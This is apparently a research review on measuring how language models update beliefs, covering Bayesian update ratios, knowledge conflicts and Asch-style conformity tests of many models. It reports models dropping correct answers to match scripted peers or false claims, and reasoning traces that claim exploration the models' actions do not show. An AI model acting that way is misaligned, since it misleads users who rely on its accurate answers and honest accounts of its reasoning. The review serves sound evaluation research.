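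The method tests whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other. A model could assign a high probability to most social observers admiring Shakespeare, update consistently with that estimate, and get a high coefficient whether or not the estimate is accurate. All the models tested were base models with at most about 15 billion parameters, so the result does not transfer directly to chat assistants.

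### Stating the reliability of the evidence

If the prompt states how reliable the evidence is, researchers don't have to rely on the model's likelihoods. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second message gave the choice of an adviser, a fictitious language model, and its stated accuracy on such questions, from 50% to 100%. Suppose the model was 80% confident in its choice and an adviser with a stated accuracy of 70% chose the other option. Multiplying the model's odds of 4 to 1 by 0.3/0.7 gives 1.7 to 1, so its confidence should fall to 63%.

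The second message came in two versions, one showing the model's first answer and one with "xx" in its place. The researchers had recorded the model's confidence in that answer in both cases, so they could measure changes of mind even when the model had no record of its earlier choice. Experiments on people can't do this because people remember what they chose.

Gemma 3 12B, the main model, followed opposing advice far more often when its first answer was hidden (85.0% of cases) than when it was visible (39.2%). The next table gives the model's final confidence in its first choice minus the confidence that Bayes' rule prescribes, averaged over trials.

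| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees with the first answer | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposes the first answer | −0.30 | +0.09 |

With no advice and no visible answer, the model's confidence was almost exactly right. Showing it its own answer raised its confidence by 0.21, although this gave it no new information. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice raised it 1.10 times as much as it should have. When the answer was visible, opposing advice still had about twice the effect it should have had, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. In that condition, the boost and the overreaction largely cancelled, so the model appeared to respond slightly too little to opposing advice.

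Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model simply copies an answer it can see. They asked it which of two numbers was even and always displayed the wrong choice as its own earlier answer. The model replaced that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its real one, so it was evidently still processing the question.

The figures of 2.58 and 1.10 are ratios of changes in confidence, not in log-odds, which exaggerates an asymmetry that may well be real. Suppose a model is 80% confident, receives advice with 80% accuracy, and moves exactly twice as far as it should in log-odds whichever way the advice points. Opposing advice takes its confidence from 80% to 20% instead of 50%, a ratio of 2.0. Supporting advice takes it to 98.5% instead of 94.1%, a ratio of only 1.3, because confidence can't rise above 100%.

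The points at which the model changed its mind are more telling. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule switches when its initial confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not whenever its confidence was below these levels:

| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Bayesian switching point | Observed switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
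| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The model overreacted most when the evidence was weakest. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-option question provides no information, and the prompt said that 50% was chance, so the model should have ignored the advice. If a 50% switching rate corresponds to final odds of 1 to 1, the other two rows imply update ratios of about 6 and 3.8.

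All these numbers depend on how the researchers converted the model's output into confidence. They divided its log-odds by 3.3, a factor chosen to make confidence match accuracy. Without the division, every change in log-odds would have been 3.3 times as large, but the change prescribed for advice of a given accuracy would have stayed the same. Anyone who compares update ratios between studies should check for such a correction.

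### Sampling a belief before and after the evidence

Repeated sampling can also measure how a model's belief changes. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a system that searches datasets for surprising findings. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and asks GPT-4o 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the results. A search algorithm then spends more time on lines of inquiry where the results overturned the model's belief.

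The counts define a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about an unknown proportion. If k of 30 prior answers are "true", the prior is Beta(1 + k, 31 − k). To form the posterior, the answers given after the model is shown the results are added to both counts. Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the prior and the posterior. Agarwal and colleagues use "surprisal" in their own sense, to mean that the average belief has crossed 0.5.

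The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o would combine old beliefs with new evidence without help. GPT-4o initially gave a belief of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it was shown 25 supporting and 25 contradicting facts, its belief fell to 0.51, about what one would expect if it had considered only the 50 facts and ignored its earlier belief. The researchers' own calculation gave 0.74.

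The 0.74 benchmark depends on a choice to give the answers before and after the facts equal weight. For instance, 30 "true" answers out of 30 followed by 15 out of 30 give (1 + 30 + 15)/62 = 0.74. But if the facts on the two sides are equally strong, their likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds form of Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.96. The researchers later added a setting for how much weight the evidence receives. GPT-4o moved too far by either standard, but by how much depends on the standard. The test also covered only one hypothesis and one model, so it is an illustration, not an estimate of how GPT-4o usually behaves.

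Sampling also distorts the measured beliefs. The system asked for beliefs at a temperature of 0.7, which divides log-odds by 0.7. A token probability of 0.75 for "true" then produces "true" 83% of the time, and every change in log-odds becomes 1.43 times as large. A model whose token probabilities followed Bayes' rule exactly would therefore have an update ratio of 1.43. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this. In a February 2026 revision, the researchers instead replaced the true-or-false choice with five categories, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because yes-or-no answers overstated moderate beliefs.

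Asking a model whether something is surprising is the easiest way to measure surprise, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the model's beliefs before and after it sees the evidence. When the system searched for large changes in belief, 67% of the surprising findings also surprised people with advanced degrees in scientific and technical fields. When it searched for hypotheses that GPT-4o called surprising, the figure was 11%.

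### Inferring overreaction without known likelihoods

In most realistic tasks, nobody knows the likelihood of the evidence. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM SEQUENTIAL DECISION MAKING UNDER UNCERTAINTY IN BIOCHEMICAL DOMAINS*, studied models that choose which proteins, molecules or reactions to test next. They used the fact that no Bayesian reasoner can predict the direction of its own next update. If it expected its belief to fall, it would already have lowered that belief.

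In the machine part example, a fault report has a probability of 0.26 and moves the belief from 0.90 to 0.69. A clean report has a probability of 0.74 and moves it to 0.97. The average belief after a report is 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.97 = 0.90, the same as before the report. A model whose belief falls to 0.40 after a fault report, but which otherwise updates correctly, ends up at 0.82 on average, so an observer could predict the downward drift in its beliefs.

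Two statistics detect this kind of drift. The Martingale score is the slope in a regression of belief changes on current beliefs. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, which indicates overreaction, while a positive slope indicates entrenchment. Excess movement is the movement in beliefs minus the reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For the Bayesian reasoner in the example, the expected movement and the expected reduction in uncertainty are both 0.030. For the model that falls to 0.40, movement is 0.138 and the reduction is 0.016, an excess of 0.12.

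Akke and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a budget of 30 to 100 experiments in each of seven search problems. After each batch, the models saw the results and chose the next batch. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, read their written reasoning and estimated how likely each model thought it was that a given ingredient belonged to the best combination. The researchers derived a second set of beliefs from the experiments the models chose. The two sets correlated at 0.76.

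Both statistics are sensitive to errors in measuring beliefs. If the judge's estimate is too high at one step by chance, it will probably be lower at the next because of regression to the mean, which looks like a belief that rose too far and fell back. In a simulation with a perfectly rational reasoner and noisy readings, the uncorrected Martingale score was −0.035 and the excess movement 0.024, so both statistics wrongly indicated overreaction. To correct the slope, the researchers use the belief from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the current change. For excess movement, they estimate the contribution of noise and subtract it. After correction, both statistics were close to zero for the simulated reasoner.

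With the correction applied, every language model still overreacted on all six problems in which the researchers measured beliefs. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much on the first update as on later ones. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced the chemistry in the prompt with meaningless labels such as cars and trees.

The correction assumes that the judge's errors at successive steps are independent. If the judge misreads a model in the same way for two or three steps and then stops, some false overreaction will remain. Updates are also unpredictable only on average over the outcomes the reasoner itself expects. A model with confident but wrong ideas about chemistry would have to revise them in a predictable direction even if it weighed each result correctly. The results with meaningless labels suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because the models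 had no chemistry to be wrong about, although they may still have started with arbitrary preferences.

### Conflicts between stored knowledge and context

A prompt may contradict a fact that a model learned in training and stores in its parameters. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Conformity tests also create such conflicts, by showing the model peers who all give the same wrong answer, but in this section the conflicting claim comes from a document or the user.

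In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with several kinds of passage and asked how confident they were. Supporting evidence should raise confidence, conflicting evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should not change it. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

| Passage in the prompt | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
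|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73.0% |
| Correct supporting evidence | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| The same, with false sentences added | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Evidence rewritten to be false | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Evidence for a different question | 0.861 | 70.0% |

Conflicting evidence lowered confidence from 0.925 to 0.875, but a passage about another topic, which should not have lowered it at all, lowered it slightly more. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern more strongly, with confidence falling from 0.851 to 0.827 after false evidence and to 0.714 after irrelevant evidence. Without the irrelevant passage as a control, a researcher would have attributed the drop to the contradiction, when any unhelpful text can produce it.

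False evidence could even raise confidence. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence rose from 0.740 to 0.931 after it read faulty reasoning, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. This may be because Kim and colleagues measured confidence in whatever answer the model currently gave. A model that accepts the faulty reasoning switches to a new answer and reports high confidence in it. Its belief in the original answer may have dropped as Bayes' rule requires, but this method would not detect the drop. Kumaran and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring confidence in the model's first choice throughout.

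The models also had trouble with unreliable reasons for correct answers. When passages reached the right answer through a guess or a vague memory, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions rose to 88.0%, so the model used the information, but its stated confidence fell slightly to 0.902. In a separate comparison, more reliable evidence, such as a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, did produce higher stated confidence. Both models are now old, so the results are more useful for designing such tests than for judging current systems.

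The wording of a contradicting claim also affects whether a model accepts it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts, replaced the true answer in each with a false one, and expressed the false claim in 19 ways. They asked each model two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. After reading that London is the capital of France, a model counted as following the context only if it said that London was the capital and that Paris was not. They tested 16 open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, and used only facts that a model had answered correctly without the claim.

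Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most effective wordings. Formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals, suppositions and sentences addressed to a small child also ranked significantly above average. Tentative claims, questions, counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief ranked significantly below average.

Some of these differences are consistent with Bayes' rule. A claim attributed to a reference work is better evidence than a claim that "my brother believes", so it should have a larger effect. Talking to the model as if it were a toddler provides no comparable evidence to justify its effect. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital, the model may answer "yes" to cooperate with the supposition, so the answer does not show that its belief about France has changed.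 The same could be true of commands, since the model may simply be following an instruction.

This study's context-following rate leaves out inconsistent answers. It is the number of cases in which the model followed the context, divided by the number in which it clearly followed either the context or its stored knowledge. If a model follows the context in 30 cases out of 100, keeps to the stored fact in 30, and answers "yes" to both questions in 40, its rate is 50%, although it followed the context in only 30% of all cases. Researchers should also report the share of inconsistent answers, since these are responses to conflicting evidence too.

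### Why some results show stubbornness and others overreaction

These studies seem to contradict one another, but they differ in several ways that affect the result.

| Study | Starting point | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | Base model's own probabilities | A descriptive sentence | Moves less than half the prescribed distance |
| Kumaran and colleagues, answer hidden | Confidence recorded earlier | Advice with a stated accuracy | Large overreaction to opposition |
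| Kumaran and colleagues, answer shown | The same, with the choice visible | The same | Slight overconfidence in the first choice |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Sampled belief of 0.96 | 50 balanced facts | Prior belief almost disappears |
| Akke and colleagues | Ideas about chemistry, or none | Results of chosen experiments | Overreaction |
| Du and colleagues | Stored fact | One false claim | Varies with wording, size and tuning |

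The effect of showing the model its first answer is the clearest, because Kumaran and colleagues varied only that. The same model looked stubborn or suggestible depending on whether its earlier choice was in the prompt. Tests that leave that choice in the conversation, as Qu and colleagues' did, will therefore tend to understate how strongly new evidence affects the model.

The information available to the model also matters. Akke and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study that also used the Martingale score. There, models reasoned repeatedly about forecasts and academic papers without receiving new data, and their beliefs became entrenched. The earlier study did not correct the score for noise, but noise pushes the score toward overreaction, so it cannot have produced the entrenchment. Models may well defend a belief when they have only their own reasoning to consult and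 abandon it too quickly when new data arrives, but the two studies differ in too many other respects to prove this.

The strength of a stored belief probably works in the same direction. Du and colleagues found that larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less than smaller ones, and suggest that larger models store facts more firmly. The pattern is not general, because the instruction-tuned Qwen models stayed highly receptive at most sizes. A prior that a researcher states in the prompt, such as "There is a 90% chance that the part is sound", differs from a stored fact because it is just another sentence in the context, with no built-in priority over later ones.

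The effect of training after the base stage is harder to assess. Du and colleagues found that base models usually followed false claims at least as much as their instruction-tuned versions, except for Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed 18.1% more. But Imran and colleagues found that base models underreact to evidence. These results are compatible because the two studies used very different evidence. Du and colleagues used false claims such as "London is the capital of France", which contains an answer to the question, so a model can follow it by repeating a word. Imran and colleagues used evidence such as a taste for social observers, which does not mention Jane Austen, so the model has to work out the connection. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made GPT-4o ignore its prior, but they did not test a base model. Running both versions of one model on the same evidence,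 with the same readout, would show how instruction tuning changes the response.

The strength of the evidence may explain part of the rest. Akke and colleagues cite card-drawing experiments in which people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, and language models also overreacted to weak signals. Gemma's switching points fit this pattern, with more overreaction to 60% advice than to 70% advice. A researcher who tests only one level of reliability could therefore find either overreaction or underreaction, so it is better to test several levels and plot the update ratio against the prescribed change.

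### Checking unexpected results

Some language models work as agents, calling tools such as search engines or code interpreters and acting on the results. When a tool returns something unexpected, checking is often the best response, since the result may be a discovery or the tool may be broken. An update ratio does not measure whether the agent checks. An agent that keeps its belief at 0.9 while it runs a second test has behaved more sensibly than one that lowers its belief to 0.69 and continues without checking.

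A test needs one tool output that is expected in some runs and unexpected in others. For example, a database query might return 4,812 rows. In half of the runs, an earlier document gives the table's size as about 5,000 records, and in the other half as about 50,000. The researcher then counts how often the agent repeats the query, looks for the missing records by another route, mentions the discrepancy, or continues without comment. Because the output is identical in every run, a difference between the two halves reflects what the agent had reason to expect. An agent that double-checks everything will check at the same high rate in both halves.

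What an agent writes should not be used as a measure of what it does. The models in the biochemical study mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but kept choosing experiments close to those already in the prompt. How strongly a trace expressed the intention to explore did not correlate with how novel the chosen experiments were. A codebook that counted statements such as "I should investigate this" would therefore have overstated how much the models explored. The correlation became positive when the models received a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty, and it grew stronger when the researchers also removed the list of past results.

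Performance also doesn't reliably show whether a model uses the evidence it receives. Akke and colleagues discuss an earlier finding that models optimised just as well when researchers shuffled the outcomes among the tested candidates, which suggests that the models ignored the results. Their alternative explanation is that the models cluster their choices around whatever candidates appear in the prompt, and shuffling leaves those candidates in place. Distinguishing these explanations would require examining how the models respond to individual results.

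AutoDiscovery returns to its surprising results because its search algorithm calculates the change in belief and decides where to look next. Its behaviour is therefore little evidence of GPT-4o's own inclinations. A test of an agent's tendency to investigate has to let the model itself decide where to look.

The length of a model's written reasoning depends on much more than surprise, which limits its use as a substitute for reaction time. A longer or harder document takes more text to discuss, developers train some models to be brief, and users can set a limit or a level of effort. In the biochemical study, GPT-5.4 ran at medium effort while three of the other models had a budget of 25,000 tokens, so differences in the length of their reasoning would mainly reflect these settings.

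Comparisons within one model and one setting are more promising, provided that the evidence is worded identically in both conditions. Longer reasoning could still reflect either the improbability of the evidence or the work of revising a belief. The machine part example offers a way to separate these explanations. A serial number with a rare ending has high surprisal and no Bayesian surprise, while a fault report has lower surprisal but requires a change of belief. If reasoning is longer after the rare serial number than after a common one, its length reflects improbability. If it grows only after the fault report, its length reflects revision. The researcher should also check what the extra text contains, because a model can write more by restating the report without doing more to resolve the conflict.

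## Measuring conformity to a group's answer

In a conformity test, the conflicting evidence is an answer that other people or models appear to have given. Most tests follow Asch's experiment. The model answers a question alone, reads scripted answers from a group, and answers again, and the researcher scores the change. Depending on the researcher's choices at each step, the same model can seem unaffected by the group in one version of the test and follow it almost every time in another.

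Studies by Zhu and colleagues (October 2024) and Weng and colleagues (January 2025) are the usual starting points. The second introduced BenchForm, a set of questions and scripted group discussions. The designs of both studies are still useful, but the models they used, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### The task and the answer alone

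Asch used an easy task, comparing lines. Weng and colleagues used 3,299 multiple-choice questions from a collection of hard reasoning problems, because people conform more on difficult tasks. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou wanted a task as natural to a language model as comparing lines is to a person, and chose filling in a blank in a sentence.

Difficulty affects conformity a good deal. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.777 between Llama-3-8B's accuracy and its conformity across 57 academic subjects, so the model followed the group more in subjects it knew less well. They also found that, when answering alone, models had been more confident on questions where they never followed the group than on those where they followed it at least once.

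A conformity rate partly measures how much a model knows. If one model follows the group more often than another on the same questions, it may simply have been less sure of its answers. Researchers who compare models should report how confident each model was when it answered alone, and ideally compare the models on questions where their confidence was similar.

Researchers can also use questions of opinion. Zhu and colleagues included two sets of them and found that models moved toward the group there too. Such questions have no correct answer, so the researcher can score a shift toward the group but can't say whether it was an error.

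### Writing the group's answers

Studies usually present the group as a few lines of text in the prompt. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), for example, lists seven previous participants who all chose the same wrong letter, then gives the model its turn.

Zhu and colleagues found more conformity when participants spoke in ordinary sentences, such as "I think it is Kings", than when the prompt listed only their answers. Confident phrasing increased conformity further. Hesitant phrasing reduced it in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but increased it in Mistral and Qwen2. The increase is hard to explain if those two models were weighing how sure the participants seemed.

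The researchers also told the model in one sentence that all previous participants had chosen B, instead of listing their answers. Conformity fell substantially, although the model had the same information about the group. Anyone repeating a published test should therefore copy the format of the answers as well as the number of participants.

The researcher also has to choose which wrong answer the group gives. Qu and colleagues picked it at random from the incorrect options, while Hu and Qu used the wrong option that the model rated most likely. A random option may be absurd, and a model that rejects it may still accept a plausible one.

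### Group size and unanimity

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that in Asch's 1951 study, conformity reached its full strength with three opponents, when human subjects made errors on 33.3% of critical trials. Zhu and colleagues found that conformity generally grew with the number of other participants, which they varied from one to nine.

The size of a group is hard to vary without changing something else. Weng and colleagues kept six other agents in the prompt and reduced the number who agreed with one another. In one of their tests, this lowered Llama3-70B's error rate from 69.9% when all six agreed to 32.6% when three did. But the remaining agents gave a different answer, so the opposition grew as the majority shrank.

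A researcher can vary how many participants choose B without introducing a rival answer by having the rest give no answer. Qu and colleagues wrote lines for this purpose, such as "I am not sure about this one." The researcher can then compare a group in which three participants choose B and three are unsure with a group in which all six choose B.

These lines also make a good control. When all six peers were unsure, the four models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and Mistral-7B changed 44.3%. So when Mistral changes its answer after peers give one, that is only weak evidence that it is following them.

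The same study's test of authority has a similar problem. Qu and colleagues gave between one and five of the six peers a title such as "research director". The titled peers all chose one answer, and the untitled peers chose the opposite. With five titled peers instead of one, models moved to the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often. But that answer also had five supporters instead of one, which may explain most of the rise. A cleaner comparison gives one peer a title and leaves all the peers' answers unchanged. When those answers were mixed, adding the title raised the share of the models' correct answers that became wrong from 15.6% to 20.6%.

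In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter from an otherwise unanimous group made it much easier for the subject to resist. Zhu and colleagues tested this in language models by adding one participant who gave a different wrong answer. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 then conformed much less, while Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little to begin with, changed less. In one test by Weng and colleagues, however, Qwen2-72B's error rate rose from about 30% to 39.9% when one of six agents switched to the correct answer. Nobody has explained this result, so it is safer to test a dissenter's effect on each model than to assume it.

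Zhu and colleagues also spread the participants' answers randomly across the wrong options. Llama-3-8B's accuracy then barely fell as they added participants, so the format of a group conversation was not enough to mislead it. But scattered answers are weaker evidence for any one option than unanimous answers, and they also repeat each option fewer times, so the comparison shows that agreement matters without showing why it matters.

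### Giving the group a history

People trust a group more if it has been right before. BenchForm includes this effect in its five protocols, which are scripts that the model reads before it answers. The group always has six agents, and nobody tells the model whether their answers were correct.

| Protocol | Group's answers in earlier rounds | Group's answer in the final round | Change that counts as conformity |
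|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No group | No group | None; this is the baseline |
| Correct Guidance | No earlier rounds | Right | Wrong to right |
| Wrong Guidance | No earlier rounds | Wrong | Right to wrong |
| Trust | Right | Wrong | Right to wrong |
| Doubt | Wrong | Right | Right to wrong |

Weng and colleagues tested the largest version of each of five model families. On average, these models abandoned 23.5% of their correct answers under Wrong Guidance, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt.

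In the final round of the Doubt protocol, the group gives the right answer, so a model that answers wrongly disagrees with the group. The researchers count this as conformity, but the figure needs a different name because the behaviour is closer to distrust. The model may also be confused, since several rounds of wrong answers could disrupt its reasoning whoever gave them. A control that keeps the earlier rounds but removes the group from the final one would help to separate these explanations.

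The two error rates can differ widely within a single model, and averaging them would hide the difference. Llama3.1-8B abandoned 35.3% of its correct answers under Wrong Guidance and 91.2% under Doubt. Qwen2-7B abandoned 95.3% under Wrong Guidance and 27.5% under Doubt. Qwen2-7B usually went along with the group whether the group was right or wrong, so it abandoned fewer correct answers when the group was right.

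### Whether the model sees its first answer

Qu and colleagues let the model see its first answer and tell it that it may keep or change that answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou start a new conversation for every trial, so the model, like Asch's subjects, has no earlier answer to keep or change.

Whether the model can see its own first answer can change the result completely, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma. Rates from the two kinds of test do not belong in the same ranking, because showing the answer tests whether the model will abandon a position it has already taken, while hiding it tests how much the group affects a fresh judgement.

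Researchers can also ask the model why it changed its answer, but the replies are a poor measure of influence. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about cases the researchers had scored as conformity. Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260. The difference may reflect how the models explain their answers more than how they reached them.

### Scoring changes in both directions

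The harmful revision rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. The beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. A test that reports only harmful revision gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer, even when everyone else is right.

Qu and colleagues measured both. In their baseline, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. They compared this mixed group with groups of six peers who were all wrong or all correct.

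| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Gemma has by far the lowest rate of harmful revision, and Qwen has the highest. But when all six peers gave the correct answer, Gemma still kept 95% of its mistakes, while Qwen corrected nearly all of its own.

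Which behaviour is better depends on how accurate the peers are. Suppose both models start with 60% of their answers correct, the peers always agree with one another, and a model keeps a correct answer when the peers confirm it. If the peers are right 90% of the time, Qwen's accuracy rises to 89.6% and Gemma's to 60.7%. If they are right only half the time, Qwen falls to 51.0% and Gemma to 55.5%. A model that never revised would stay at 60% in both cases. Qwen ends up about as accurate as its peers, so it improves only if they are more accurate than it was at the start.

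Users would want a model to follow the group when the group is right and resist when it is wrong, but prompts that asked for more thought made models less likely to follow the group in both cases. When Qu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, harmful revision under all-wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, averaged over prompts with and without a titled peer. Beneficial revision under all-correct peers also fell, from 52.7% to 32.5%. Asking the models to reflect on the conversation before a final answer had a similar effect, with harmful revision at 41.2% and beneficial revision at 33.4%. Both prompts would have looked successful if only harmful revision had been scored.

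Qu and colleagues draw a further conclusion, that models are easier to mislead than to correct. All-wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47.3 points over the mixed group, while all-correct peers raised beneficial revision by only 18.8 points. There are several reasons to be cautious about this comparison:

- The mixed group already favours the correct answer, which has three votes to one for each of its rivals. Moving to all-correct peers adds three votes for the correct answer, but moving to all-wrong peers adds five votes for one wrong answer and removes all three for the correct one.
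- Questions that a model gets wrong alone are probably harder, as the researchers note, so its peers may have less chance of helping.
- The pattern does not hold in every model. In Mistral, beneficial revision rose by 15.5 points and harmful revision by 9.6.

Another of their results avoids some of these problems because it covers only questions that the models had answered wrongly. When all six peers agreed on an answer, the models switched to it in 52.7% of cases if it was correct and 56.8% if it was another wrong answer. After a mistake, then, a model was about as likely to follow its peers to a second mistake as to the correct answer. I'm more confident that these models rarely distinguish good advice from bad than that bad advice influences them more.

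### A threshold-shaped response

A test that keeps the number of disagreeing peers fixed can miss how abruptly a model's behaviour changes as that number grows. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had already answered "Yes" or "No" to a question about green energy, mandatory vaccination or responsible AI. They then told it what percentage of its ten peers had given the opposite answer, and asked again. They varied this percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and ran each version 30 times.

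As more peers disagreed, the chance that a model changed its answer followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first, rising steeply over a narrow range, and then levelling off near certainty. Gemini did not usually switch until more than 70% of its peers disagreed. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers tested on a smaller set of questions, switched when only a minority disagreed.

A curve that looks like a social tipping point can arise even if every opposing peer adds the same amount to the log-odds of switching. Suppose the log-odds start at −5 and each opposing peer adds 1. The probability of a switch is then 0.7% with no opposing peers, 12% with three, 50% with five, 88% with seven and 99.3% with ten. The S shape comes from converting log-odds to probabilities. A model that started at −7 would reach 50% at seven peers. The different thresholds of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini may therefore reflect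 how strongly each favoured the assigned answer at the start, rather than how each responds to a group.

The choice of group size also affects comparisons between models. With six opposing peers, the model that starts at −5 switches 73% of the time and the one that starts at −7 switches 27% of the time. With ten, they switch 99% and 95% of the time, so they look almost the same. Testing several group sizes and reporting the switch rate at each one avoids this problem.

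Two features of the prompt make the thresholds harder to interpret. It included an instruction to take peers' responses into account, so a model that switched was partly following an instruction. The model's earlier answer was also invented. If Gemini would normally answer "Yes" when asked whether it supports green energy, but the prompt assigns it a "No", a switch to "Yes" may be a return to its usual answer. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found different thresholds for switching from "Yes" to "No" and from "No" to "Yes", and the model's own preferences could explain some of the difference. Asking each question without peers or an assigned answer would show how much.

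### Six frontier models and the plausibility of the answer

In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou ran the most informative test of current models, using two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only ten sentences but asked every question 100 times, which let them compare whole distributions of answers.

The researchers first had each model fill in the blank freely, 100 times per sentence. In one sentence, hikers face a hard climb but have heard stories about the view at the top, and the missing word describes that view. GPT-6 Sol most often wrote "breathtaking". Any word that a model wrote in at least 5% of trials counted as one of its preferred words, and "spectacular" also qualified for GPT-6 Sol.

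Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then supplied words that the tested model had never written, at three distances in meaning from its favourite word. For GPT-6 Sol's hikers, "astonishing" was near, "impressive" was medium and "obstructed" was far. Each multiple-choice question offered two of the words under study and two distant ones as fillers. The tested model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all chosen the word it had picked less often. Every trial was a new conversation at a temperature of 1, and the order of the options varied in the same way across conditions.

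The table gives the average conformity shift toward the participants' word, with ten participants and the model's favourite word as the alternative.

| Word the participants chose | Mean shift | Questions with a significant rise at any group size |
|---|---|---|
| Another of the model's preferred words | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| Near in meaning | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| Medium | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
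| Far | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

A single participant shifted the models' choices by 22 points toward another preferred word. The effect grew as the number of participants rose to five, and changed by less than 3 points on average between five and ten. The models almost never chose the fillers, so nearly all the movement was between the two words being compared.

Comparisons within the same model and sentence support most of the ordering. The shift toward a preferred word exceeded the shift toward a near one by 14 to 19 points, depending on group size, and the shift toward medium words was reliably larger than the shift toward far ones. The difference between near and medium words was small and not statistically significant.

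The averages hide some extreme results. GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" or "astonishing" when it was alone. When two participants chose "spectacular", the model chose it 99 times out of 100, but when two chose "astonishing", it still never did. The baseline scores didn't predict this difference. A hundred trials can't distinguish a word with a probability of 0.5% from one with a probability of one in a million, though much less influence would be needed to make the model choose the first.

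This could explain the whole pattern. Suppose the participants' answers always multiply the odds of their word by 20. A word that the model chooses 40% of the time alone would rise to 93%, a word at 5% would rise to 51%, and a word at 0.1% would rise only to 2%, so the same influence would produce shifts of 53, 46 and 2 points. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou label the preferred words "informational" and the others "normative", after Deutsch and Gerard, but say they don't claim that the models feel social pressure. The labels are still misleading, because a word's plausibility does not determine why a model adopts it, and a single kind of influence could produce these results.

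With ten participants, the average shift toward another preferred word varied by model, from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Averaging the per-question results in the appendix gives 68 for GPT-6 Sol, 43 for Gemini 4 Argon, 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 36 for GPT-6 Luna. This ranking is only a rough guide, because each model had its own preferred words and so answered different questions. Gemini 4 Argon had only two such questions, with shifts of 0 and 85 points.

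Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved away from the group on one question. Alone, it described a gallery with few visitors as "deserted" 43% of the time. After ten participants chose that word, it used it 2% of the time. This change enters the model's average as −41 percentage points and partly cancels its strong conformity on other questions, so a researcher should report the spread across questions along with the mean.

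The levelling-off after five participants also has more than one cause. Gemini 3.8 Flash often reached 100% with two or five participants, so it could rise no further. GPT-6 Sol followed larger groups less. On a sentence about rainforest destruction, its shift toward "indiscriminate" was 64 points with two participants, 49 with five and 29 with ten. Perhaps ten identical answers looked less like independent judgements, but the experiment does not test this.

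These results give little evidence that frontier models conform in Asch's sense. In his experiments, the majority chose a line that was plainly wrong. The closest equivalent here is a far word, such as "disgusting" for a soup that turned out surprisingly good, and no model ever adopted one in place of its favourite. A model that switches from "breathtaking" to "spectacular" loses no accuracy, since both words fit. Following other people's choice between two good answers may even be sensible when the question asks for the most appropriate one.

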